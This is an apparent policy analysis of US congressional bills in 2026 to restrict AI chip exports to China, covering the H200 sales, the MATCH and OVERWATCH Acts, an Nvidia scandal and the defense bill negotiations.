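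Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, objected that foreign buyers would distrust products that the US government seemed to control, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The worry is reasonable, particularly for governments that want computing power outside US control. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track processors for American audits. The company evidently expected those customers to accept some tracking.

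The MATCH Act would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allies to stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. If the allies did not adopt matching controls within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

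The MATCH Act would constrain the president's diplomacy. In 2022 the Biden administration could keep negotiating until Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow its controls. Under the act, a president who thought a deal was close could not just wait, and could not easily hold back the equipment controls as leverage in talks with Beijing. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. But a fixed deadline could also help American diplomats by convincing allies that the threat is real.

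Some members also support the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand executive power by giving the Commerce Department more tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Members who want tougher controls therefore do not always want to reduce the president's power.

### The case against the bills

The simplest objection is that 535 legislators should not review export licenses, because they are not chip engineers, they have little time, and some represent districts with factories or data centers that a sale would affect. Licenses contain trade secrets, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Members might also object to a harmless sale because voting against China is popular.

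Only two committees would receive the documents, and most members would never see them. A sale would go ahead unless overwhelming majorities in Congress acted to block it, so the review could not give a few members control over chip sales. That threshold also weakens the case for the review, because it may leave Congress with too little power to do much good.

Delay would matter less for chip sales to China than for sales to allies. The H200 sales took months to win American approval, and Beijing then held up most of the chips, so another 30 days would not have changed much. The delay could matter more if a Chinese company had to choose between ordering from Huawei immediately and waiting for an American license that might take a month or two. The bill also forbids general licenses, so each approval would need its own submission, adding work for an agency that is already slow.

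The argument about lost sales is more serious. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urges Congress to leave chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Nvidia and AMD also lobbied the administration to remove or soften the measures, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Sacks defends the sales as a way to keep Chinese AI dependent on American products.

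The ban would cost Nvidia little at first, however, because the administration already excludes Blackwell chips from sales to China. Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump might later allow those sales. The larger immediate loss would come from canceling H200 licenses, but Nvidia had already stopped shipping those chips by mid-November, so the amount would depend on whether Nvidia wanted to resume sales and Beijing would let it.

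The H200 rule caps a company's sales to China at half of what it ships to American customers. Khawam calculates that this would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips if sales resumed, about twice the output expected from Chinese factories in 2026, measured in equivalent chips. If China's main constraint is the quantity of chips, then the more Nvidia earns from these sales, the more they help Chinese AI companies. AI developers and chipmakers have different interests on this issue. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and does not sell chips, supports tighter controls, and Roll Call cites reporting that it stayed out of the industry campaign against the bills.

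The best technical objection is to the limit on new chips, which is set at 4,800 units of processing performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C already reaches about 12,000. The ban could therefore stop Nvidia from selling a new chip that was worse than one China makes, while still allowing BIS to license the more powerful H200 because it went on sale earlier. The limit would make sense as a way to prevent companies from gaming the rules, and even a mediocre chip is useful in a shortage. But the limit will fall further behind as Chinese chips improve, and BIS could not correct it for at least 18 months.

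A statutory ban would also stop the president from offering Blackwell chips in the next negotiation with China. Trump has previously eased export controls in exchange for access to Chinese minerals. Supporters of a ban consider this limit an advantage, and it can help negotiators, since American officials could truthfully tell Beijing that they had no power to make the concession. A ban is less useful if the president thinks a limited sale would secure something more valuable, such as an agreement on AI safety.

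Sacks's constitutional complaint is the weakest of these objections. Congress delegated this power and has taken some of it back before. After a controversy over technology transfers to China, it used the defense bill for 1999 to move control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

### What committees can already do

Congress can already get information about export licenses without the OVERWATCH Act. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give license information to the committees that oversee it when a committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. In December 2025 Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrats on the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, used this power to request information about H200 licenses.

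The right to request information is valuable because, unlike a subpoena, it does not depend on the majority party. But members generally have to keep what they receive confidential, and if the department ignores a minority member's request, that member cannot issue a subpoena. Members also have to know when to ask, whereas the OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to send each license to the committees before approving it.

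Congress could also use its annual spending bills to forbid BIS to spend money processing licenses for a named type of chip. This would work much like a ban for as long as the law lasted, and the president could block it only by vetoing the department's whole budget. Congress already uses a similar rider to stop agencies from requiring licenses for small shipments of gun parts to Canada. Committees can also put instructions about AI chips in the reports that accompany spending bills. These instructions do not bind BIS, but officials who ignore them risk a smaller budget the next year.

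Hearings make a decision more difficult to defend in public. They had little effect on the H200 policy for most of 2026, but in November they became much harder for Nvidia and the administration to avoid.

### The Nvidia scandal and the defense bill

Huang resigned that month after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Two people told Reuters that White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary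 Lutnick, whom lawmakers accused of failing to oversee Nvidia's exports properly.

Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Staff and members of two House committees interviewed him on December 1, and he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. When he said he supported restrictions, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Senators also voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a hearing on December 17, according to a headline from Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan.

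The bills already had majority support before the scandal. The House committee had voted 42–2 ten months earlier, and the Senate's manager's amendment had included all three measures since July. After the scandal, the few people who decide what goes into the final defense bill changed their position. In 2025, lobbying had been enough to remove a measure that the Senate had already passed. After November, defending Nvidia's sales to China had become politically dangerous for Republicans, and House and Senate leaders agreed to include the three bills. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last to agree, on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

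That sequence is not a very reassuring model of oversight. Congress had most of the relevant facts about the H200 sales by January 2026, including the chip's performance and the rule's weak safeguards, but it took an alleged affair with a suspected spy to get the bills past the last obstacles. A future president may make an equally consequential decision with no such scandal to prompt Congress to act.

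Trump's position was still uncertain in early December. The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, and in September a spokesman defended its export controls as the most rigorous in modern history. Banks has tried to make the ban easy to accept by presenting it as a way to write Trump's own policy into law. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent and expected the White House to win concessions first.

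The defense bill gives Congress leverage that a separate chip bill would not, but the president can still veto it. Trump vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Both houses overrode the veto within ten days.
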